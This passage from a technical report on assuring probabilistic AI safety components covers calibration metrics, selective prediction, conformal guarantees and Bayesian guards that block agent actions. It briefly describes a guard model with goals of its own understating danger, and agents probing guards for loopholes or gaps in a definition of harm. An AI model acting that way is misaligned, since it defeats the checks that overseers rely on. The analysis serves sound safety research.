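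Both numbers depend on how the tester draws the bins. A component might give 100 answers a score of 0.92, all of them right, and another 100 a score of 0.98, 90 of them right. With a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 raises the ECE to 0.08. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found this kind of underestimate in real tests with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used.

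Too many bins cause the opposite mistake. If each bin holds only one case, the share of correct answers in it is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated component that scores everything 0.9 shows a gap of 0.1 nine times out of ten and a gap of 0.9 otherwise, so its ECE is about 0.18 instead of zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) examined how this bias varies with the sample size and the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data would justify twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a separately trained classifier, but its estimate depends on how good that classifier is. An assessor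 who reads "ECE 0.02" in a safety case should therefore ask how many cases and bins the developer used.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network based on a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

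Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become miscalibrated because of how they are trained. Training penalises a network more heavily the lower the probability it gives to the right answer. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were more miscalibrated, though they didn't claim to have proved the cause.

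They recommended a simple repair called *temperature scaling*. The developer divides the network's raw outputs by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. In a yes-or-no decision, a T of 2 changes a score of 0.98 to 0.88. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled cases kept out of training. This lowered the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible repair with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted chance patterns in a small dataset.

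Temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged, so it can't reduce the miss rate. It also assumes that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases the component handles in use, and calibration can fail on unfamiliar data.

### Language models and safety classifiers

Overconfidence persists in newer systems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading language model to estimate its chances of resolving each of 87 research-level mathematics problems and then to attempt them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine problems (10%). The estimates still carried some information, since a problem it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

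Research mathematics is an extreme test, and calibration seems to depend heavily on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a safety component, because the hard cases are the ones it should hand over. A buyer also can't assume that a better model has better confidence scores. Among 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated. Two of the models did beat the benchmark's human tester.

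Results for safety classifiers are more relevant here. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public collections of harmful and harmless text into one test of about 1,400 items, split roughly evenly between the two, and had six general-purpose language models decide whether to flag each item. All six were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.126 to 0.368, and a second binning method gave almost the same figures. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B's scores were so inflated that its best temperature was 9, which lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.62.

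A classifier with a low ECE can still be unsafe. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE of the six but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, so its high scores were almost exactly right on harmful items (an ECE of 0.030) and badly wrong on harmless ones (0.730). Even a calibrated classifier would show some gap, because sorting items by their true answer separates right flags from wrong ones. But a single temperature can't remove the gap, because it lowers a given score by the same amount whether the item is harmful or harmless.

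Hu also tested four "guard models", which are trained specifically to screen content. They gave fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a measure that matters more for handovers, the share of all cases that a classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. A rule that hands over only cases scored at 90% or below would catch none of these errors. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best guard models at telling harmful from harmless text, but their confidence was less reliable than that of weaker models. The paper's own model came out best calibrated, so independent tests would be useful.

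Calibration on a balanced test also doesn't carry over to real traffic. On a test where half the items are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful in real use, as in the earlier example, the same evidence implies a probability of about 1 in 11,000. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but for bioweapons requests they can only estimate it roughly.

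### Handing over the doubtful cases

A component that may decline to answer makes *selective predictions*. For a threshold t on the confidence score, two numbers describe it:

coverage = probability that the score is at least t

selective risk = probability that the answer is wrong, given that the score is at least t

Raising t normally lowers both. The overall error rate also depends on whoever handles the remaining cases:

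overall error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of the fallback

Suppose an eye screener is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients, and it passes the 2,000 with the lowest confidence scores to a specialist. If 400 of its errors are among them, it makes only 100 errors on the other 8,000, so its error rate on the cases it keeps, called the selective risk, is 1.25%. If the specialist is wrong about 10% of the referred patients, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 3%. If the specialist is wrong about 20% of them, the overall rate stays at 5% and the clinic has paid for 2,000 extra examinations. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, only about 100 errors would be among the 2,000 referred patients, and the selective risk would stay at about 5%.

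The gain therefore depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which is separate from how well they are calibrated. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, Rabanser concludes that calibration alone cannot fix mistakes in ranking. In a yes-or-no decision, temperature scaling lowers the scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so the same cases go to the specialist at any given coverage. In Hu's tests, the probabilities that models stated in words were better calibrated than those computed from their raw outputs, but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A developer who chose between them by ECE would therefore have picked the worse signal for deciding which cases to hand over.

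An example from Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, makes the limit clear. Every answer gets a score of 0.8, 80% of the answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, and anyone who looked at the questions could predict the failures, but the score gives no hint of them. Dey and colleagues split the average squared gap between score and outcome into three parts:

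total = unavoidable noise + information missing from the score + error in the score's values

Recalibration can reduce only the last part. If the component had given every answer 0.9, lowering the scores to 0.8 would reduce the total from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all due to missing information, which the developer can recover only by using something besides the score, such as whether the question involves a unit of time.

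Hu tested content classifiers that hand the items they are less sure about to a reviewer. When each model handed over the less confident half, the error rate on the items it kept fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for the best model, and from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. These are small models by 2026 standards, and the test deliberately includes many tricky items. Even so, a service with 10 million requests a day could hardly pay people to review 5 million of them.

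When danger is rare, selective risk is misleading in the same way as plain accuracy. A weapons classifier that confidently passes every request has a very low selective risk but misses every dangerous request. For a component that screens for rare dangers, the useful measure is the share of *dangerous* cases that it passes with high confidence.

### Conformal prediction

How should a developer choose the threshold? *Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the scores being calibrated. The component outputs a set of possible answers, and the method ensures that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. For a target of at most 5% errors:

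1. Set aside 999 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the true answer fits the component's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the component gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error target α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
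4. For each new case, output every answer whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off for an eye screener is 0.80, so that it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If it gives a patient 0.97 for "healthy" and 0.03 for "diseased", it keeps only "healthy". If it gives 0.70 and 0.30, it keeps both answers, which is the signal to send the patient to a specialist.

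The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 999 earlier ones, their nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is at or below the cut-off when it is among the lowest 950, which happens with a probability of 95% (or slightly more if there are ties). The argument uses no theory of how the component works, unlike bounds that researchers compute from competing theories of the world. If the component's scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but many patients get both answers and go to the specialist.

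*Exchangeability* is the condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. Formally, shuffling the 1,000 cases must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one operational profile satisfy this condition, but consecutive video frames and patients photographed with a new camera don't.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used conformal methods in a system that predicts from recent camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe, such as whether a racing car will still be on the track some frames later. They tested it on two simulated tasks and on small physical cars, and reported that the conformal step gave reliable statistical bounds. They also found calibrated probabilities easier to predict over long horizons than a plain verdict of safe or unsafe. They added a separate method to adapt the predictor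 to images that drifted away from the training data.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the true rate for any one set may be lower. With 999 cases, that rate will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%, and a developer whose rate is below 95% will not know it.

The stated 5% error rate also covers all outputs, including those where the component gives both answers and so can't be wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get both answers and the others get one. The method allows 50 errors, all of which must be among the 500 patients with a single answer. The error rate where the screener acts alone can then be 10%, twice the stated rate.

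### Controlling the error rate of the accepted cases

Newer methods address both problems by bounding the selective risk itself, with a stated confidence that the bound holds for the particular calibration set used. Tan credits Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with a way to choose a threshold that accepts as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk below a target with a chosen probability. Learn then Test, a more general method, can also control other kinds of error, including the miss rate.

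Learn then Test approves a threshold only if the data refute the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. In one version, the developer lists some thresholds in advance, from the most cautious to the least. For each one, the developer calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. If that probability is below 5%, the threshold passes and the developer tries the next one. The developer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. The chance that this procedure approves a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit is at most 5%.

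With a limit of 1% on selective risk, the results might be:

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Errors | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0 | 0.7% | passes |
| 0.95 | 800 | 2 | 1.3% | passes |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 6 | 13% | fails |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.95. The 0.90 threshold fails, although its measured error rate was 0.6%, because 1,000 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of 1%.

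These methods still require extensive testing. A bound of 1 in 1,000 on selective risk takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a component with no handovers. The developer gains a population of easier cases, on which such a record is more likely. The drawback is that the other cases are handed over, and Tan points out that earlier methods maximise or report coverage without guaranteeing it at a stated confidence. A component could therefore meet its error limit by sending nearly everyone to the specialist.

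### Good averages can hide bad groups

A system can have 95% coverage overall while covering 99% in nine tenths of cases and 59% in the rest, since 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. If the smaller group is pedestrians at night, the system is wrong about 41% of them even though its 95% guarantee is valid. The conformal calculation would not reveal this, because it does not take the time of day into account.

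The same problem affects the miss rate. If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, a limit of 50 errors allows the screener to clear half of the sick patients, as long as it makes no errors on the healthy ones.

A developer can respond by running the calculation separately for each group that matters. Calibrating on 999 sick patients can ensure that the screener wrongly rules out disease in at most 5% of sick patients, and calibrating on another 999 pedestrians, all seen at night, would give a guarantee for night-time. This works as well as the original method, but each group needs its own data. If a group makes up 1% of cases, a developer has to collect about 100,000 cases to find 999 of its members.

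Smaller samples can be used, but they make it more likely that true coverage falls well below the target. With an error target of 5%, the method needs at least 19 cases per group, and with fewer it has to output every possible answer. With exactly 19, the cut-off is the largest nonconformity score among them, and there is about a 1 in 22 chance that the true coverage for that group is below 85%. Stricter targets raise the minimum to 99 cases for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

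The number of groups also grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features, such as night, rain, dark clothing and a parked car nearby, define 1,024 combinations. Collecting 999 cases of each would require about a million labelled pedestrians if all combinations were equally common, and more if the dangerous ones are rare, as is likely.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large, overlapping family, such as "at night", "in rain" and "at night in rain". An algorithm searches for a group and a score level where the outcomes differ from the scores, shifts those scores, and repeats until no large difference remains. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process ends. One case can count towards many groups, which reduces the data needed, but a group with only a handful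 of cases still can't support a reliable correction. The algorithm also needs data on which groups each case belongs to, and it protects only groups that somebody listed, so scores for wheelchair users may be as wrong as before if nobody thought to include them.

Dey and colleagues propose an audit that looks for leftover errors connected to features of the question. In their example, the gap between outcome and score averages zero overall but −0.8 among questions where the model confuses minutes with hours. The audit counts several answers to one question as a single unit of evidence because they often share a mistake. It too can find only errors related to features the auditor measures.

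This refinement can't be extended to individual cases. Statisticians have proved that, when cases vary continuously, no method can guarantee 95% for every individual without further assumptions, unless its answer sets are uselessly large. A patient who asks "how likely is it that this result is wrong for me?" can get only an answer about patients who resemble them in the recorded respects. Most medical tests have the same limit, so it isn't a decisive objection to the approach. But it makes the choice of groups a safety decision, which an assessor should examine as closely as the error rate.

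### What people do with a confidence score

When the fallback is a person, the argument also depends on people responding sensibly to the score. The evidence that they do is limited and mixed.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested displayed confidence scores in breast cancer care, using a system that was correct about 80% of the time. When the score was low, participants agreed with the system less often and took longer to make a diagnosis, as a designer would hope. High scores didn't significantly increase agreement, but they were associated with a small, statistically significant fall in diagnostic performance. The paper suggests that participants may have relied too heavily on the system, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant increase in agreement.

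People can also rely too little on a good system. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own. They then saw an AI's answers and learned that it had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8%, far below what they would probably have achieved by copying the AI every time. Explanations of the AI's answers made them more confident but no more accurate. The 76% figure described the AI's overall accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether confidence scores for individual answers would have helped participants choose which to accept.

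*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also found that AI help made 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics significantly more confident in their diagnoses without significantly improving their accuracy. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. It didn't test displayed confidence scores either, but it does show that a doctor's greater confidence is poor evidence that the combination of doctor and AI works.

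In a 2010 review that Tan cites, Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent about automated systems. They overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Training alone doesn't prevent this. A confidence display could lead doctors to overlook more problems, since they may take a high score to mean that they don't need to look closely.

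Developers can avoid part of this problem by routing cases automatically, so that the specialist examines a doubtful patient without first seeing the screener's guess. The clinic then needs enough specialists to handle these patients, and it needs to know how often specialists make mistakes on such cases, which will be harder than average. Separate tests of the screener and the specialists can't measure this, so a trial has to run both together at the planned threshold and count the sick patients the whole clinic misses. No person can take over from the pedestrian detector in time, so its fallback has to be another sensor or the brakes, and every needless handover becomes a false alarm on the road.

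## The case for blocking AI actions by a calculated probability of harm

Conformal guarantees, like test records, need labelled cases that resemble the new case. But an AI agent that runs a chemical plant may propose an action nobody has tried, which no calibration set would contain. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI instead propose a guard that calculates the probability of harm from a model of the world and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

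### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals and identified three parts they share. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, one of the paper's examples, it describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The *safety specification* defines the acceptable effects, for example by ruling out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The *verifier* uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

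Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped engineers cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. London, who defended relying on a drug's record, also thought bridge theory was good enough to calculate with. The disagreement is about whether theory can predict the effects of an AI agent's actions that well, or whether we have to rely on a record, as with drugs.

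People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check all of them. This makes the result safer, but the wider the range, the fewer AI actions will pass.

Any guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000.

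### Choosing a plausible but cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses what a verifier should do when several world models fit the data. It compares the problem to a committee in which one member has the right theory of the world but nobody knows which. A majority vote can go wrong because the right member may be in the minority. Acting on the most alarming estimate would never understate the danger, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account how plausible each theory is.

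The guard measures a theory's plausibility by its *posterior*, the probability of the theory after seeing the data. To calculate it, the guard gives each theory a starting probability, called the *prior*, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that theory, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the plant's AI proposes raising the temperature of a reactor, which may be sound, worn or faulty. The three theories start out equally probable. A low-temperature test stays quiet with a probability of 90% if the reactor is sound, 60% if it is worn and 30% if it is faulty. After three quiet tests, the guard has:

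| Theory | Chance of three quiet tests | Posterior | Harm probability of the action | Posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72.9% | 75.0% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Worn | 21.6% | 22.2% | 10% | 2.22% |
| Faulty | 2.7% | 2.8% | 60% | 1.67% |

The last column adds up to 4.6%, the average harm probability over the three theories. A guard that used this average with a limit of 5% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use the harm probability of the theory with the largest number in the last column. Here that theory is "worn", so the estimate is 10% and the guard blocks the action.

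If the true theory has the highest posterior, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability. The guard picked the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so that theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger than the true theory's, its harm probability must be at least as large.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior probability and keeps it if the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the theories are distinct, and the true one has a prior above zero. But they don't show how much data is enough. If the reactor is faulty, the guard's estimate after three quiet tests is 10%, when the true figure is 60%. A faulty reactor would produce three quiet tests in a row only 2.7% of the time, and further tests would probably expose the fault, but the guard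 has no way to detect whether it has had enough tests.

### When the data are not independent

An agent's own choices affect what it observes. If the plant's AI avoids high temperatures, for example, it collects no data about them. The data are then no longer independent draws from a fixed source, and the posterior may never settle on the true theory.

Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. The proof uses 1 divided by that posterior, a quantity that doesn't rise on average. They compare it to a share price with the same property. If such a share had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying it and selling if it did, which is impossible when the price doesn't rise on average. For the reactor, with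 a prior of 1/3 and δ of 5%, the true theory's posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1.67%.

The guard can therefore drop very improbable theories and use the highest harm probability among the rest. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior.

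With α at 1.6%, the guard keeps all three theories after three quiet tests, and its estimate is 60%. A fourth quiet test lowers the posterior of "faulty" to about 1%, so the guard drops that theory and the estimate falls to 10%. Dropping "worn" too requires eleven quiet tests in a row, which even a sound reactor would produce only about 31% of the time. Setting α to 10% would lower the estimate to 10% after three quiet tests, but the guarantee would hold with a probability of less than 70% instead of 95%.

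### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, a standard type of problem called a bandit. Each lever had ten visible features, each either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features counted towards the reward. A lever's average reward was the number of those features it had, and random noise made each reward vary. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, set at about the average reward of the best lever. The agent favoured levers that it expected to give high rewards, so its goal conflicted with its safety.

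An episode lasted up to 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guard rejected every lever. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guard at several rejection thresholds, where the threshold is the estimated harm probability above which a guard rejects a lever:

| Guard | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
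| Averages over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guard |
| Largest product of posterior and harm probability | Very cautious, like the next guard with a small α |
| Highest harm probability among the theories kept | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |

Even the cheating guard let many agents die at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, about 93% of agents would die within 25 pulls. With the fourth guard, rewards rose with α at first, but at a threshold of 0.1 they fell again when α was high, because so many agents died early.

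At intermediate values of α, the fourth guard performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Those values are too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. The hidden list could take 1,024 forms, all equally probable at the start, so any guarantee requires an α below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires one below about 0.00005. The fourth guard was clearly safer than averaging only when α was so small that the agent could do almost nothing.

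Bengio and colleagues also found that, for larger values of α, the fourth guard's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability far more often than the theorem requires. But for levers with a true harm probability of 50%, a guard with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Its good average came from the safer levers. Similarly, a conformal predictor can have good coverage on average but poor coverage of pedestrians at night.

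The experiment was also easier than real use because the true theory was always on the list, no other theory had a higher prior, and 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to check one by one.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

For real actions, the probabilities would have to come from a large learned model, which might itself be untrustworthy. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of deception and self-interest, and developers then train them to give answers that people like. If the model used as the guard had picked up goals of its own, it could understate a danger to let an action through.

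*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI Predictor, a design meant to prevent this. It would estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Before training, a separate process labels every record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something a particular source said. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. The predictor learns that the claim was made and separately estimates the probability that it is true.

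Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. It may predict that publishing a forecast would cause a bank run, but training doesn't push it toward or away from causing one. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested". Surrounding software, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the odds of harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by a set limit or more. Because this rule measures the relative increase in the odds of harm, a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts the same as a rise from 10% to about 18%. The developer still has to decide separately how much total risk is acceptable.

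The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than a set amount of risk even with the guard in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a million.

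The proof is short once one assumes that C exists, so the case depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, and that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guard for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

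Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a great deal, though, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The chance of such a blind spot might be closer to 1% than to 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also accept that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a group would show that R is not small, but finding none wouldn't show that R is small.

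The paper's argument also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and agents that developers build around the predictor. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, so a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The paper sets requirements for the labelling process but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to future work.

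The case also depends on the total risk staying acceptable over a whole deployment. Limiting the risk of each answer doesn't ensure this, even if the guard uses the exact posterior. Suppose the limit on each increase in log-odds is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers adds 0.005. If the increases add up, the odds of harm rise about 150-fold without the guard blocking anything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a total risk budget for the system, but they leave the details for later.

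### If the true theory is missing

The proofs in the 2024 paper require the true theory to be among those the guard considers, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a guard's only theories are that a coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, but the coin is fair. The posterior will swing between the two theories forever, repeatedly coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. If an action were safe under one theory and deadly under the other, the guard would keep switching between allowing and blocking it, often with great confidence.

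With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories come closest to the truth, in the sense of predicting the data best. Such a theory could predict ordinary days at the plant almost perfectly and be wrong about explosions.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a much larger list of theories, which can be written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. That should be enough to express every known scientific model, but a list that long makes most priors tiny. If the prior halves with every extra bit of length, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰. For the 2024 bound to apply, α would have to be smaller still, so the guard would have to keep every rival theory until the evidence against it was overwhelming. Such evidence can accumulate when theories disagree about everyday events, but not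 when they disagree only about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over an unexplained test score, but a clearly stated assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the AI that needs guarding could have that model while the guard lacks it.

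### When the posterior is only approximate

Each extra yes-or-no feature in the bandit experiment would double the number of theories, so 100 features would give about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to check. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues suggested training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly, which makes the guard itself a probabilistic safety component. Their bounds assume the exact posterior and don't cover the network's errors. They also worry that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the guard's estimates. Ordinary test samples don't measure this adversarial pressure.

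The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the network's estimates are never more than 2 percentage points too low, a guard can keep the true probability of harm from any allowed action at or below 5% by blocking every action estimated above 3%. That 2-point limit is hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that overconfident answers become rarer as training continues, but they accept that any predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries. An assessor would need representative tests with known answers to find out whether those queries include the dangerous ones, so the guard would still need a record of measured performance.

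### Defining harm

A guard can calculate the probability of harm only if someone has defined harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a powerful AI may find actions that score well on the substitute and still cause harm.

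Narrower rules are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also note that developers can often specify what safety means for a whole system even when they can't specify what each part should do. For example, requiring that a car not hit anyone is much easier than defining mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image.

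For broader rules, Bengio and colleagues would let the guard keep several interpretations of harm and weigh them as it would competing theories. This helps because harm and *recorded* harm look identical in the data until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the guard will very probably keep both interpretations until then. If the definition of harm includes tampering, the guard could block the first attempt at it.

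The 2026 paper leaves people to choose the definition of harm and doesn't claim to solve that problem. Bengio and colleagues argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because they use it only in the guard and in their analysis, and never train the predictor to minimise harm. This keeps the predictor from learning to exploit gaps in the definition, but an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes the guard would still be searching for those gaps.

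### Blocking too much

The reactor guard needed eleven quiet tests in a row to bring its estimate down to 1%, and the safest bandit guards stopped the agent from doing almost anything. More data won't always reduce this caution because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, the theory that the reactor is safe until next March and then explodes fits all the data collected before March. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour for the agent, but they list excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

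Dalrymple and colleagues also call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the guaranteed safe AI programme. Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the programme as speculative is therefore close to what its supporters say about its more ambitious forms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect narrower versions to be useful sooner, for example in DNA synthesisers, or in login systems that provably can't admit anyone without the right credentials.

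The right limit depends on what happens when an action is refused, and refusing isn't always safe. The chemical plant can leave its reactor at the current temperature, but a car on a motorway can't safely switch off its controller. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore give such a system a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state when the main AI is disabled.

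## The case for relying on such components only behind conventional safeguards

Dependability engineers, who build and assess computers for aircraft, railways and power stations, start from the trustworthy backup that Dalrymple and colleagues would keep in reserve. They use "dependable" to cover safe, secure and reliable. They hold that nobody can yet justify trusting a learned component with lives, so a system's safety should depend on simpler parts around it. This argument was first made about ordinary software, long before learned programs were good enough for anyone to consider relying on them.

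### What testing can't show

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a good estimate would require more failures and therefore a longer test.

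The best news a test can bring is that nothing failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much that news is worth. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, that the test conditions match real use, and that the assessor starts with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure,

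chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To have even odds of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 115,000 years, or 115 years with a thousand copies running at once. Even odds are poor for a component that keeps an aircraft in the air, and by the same formula, a 95% chance would require 19 billion hours.

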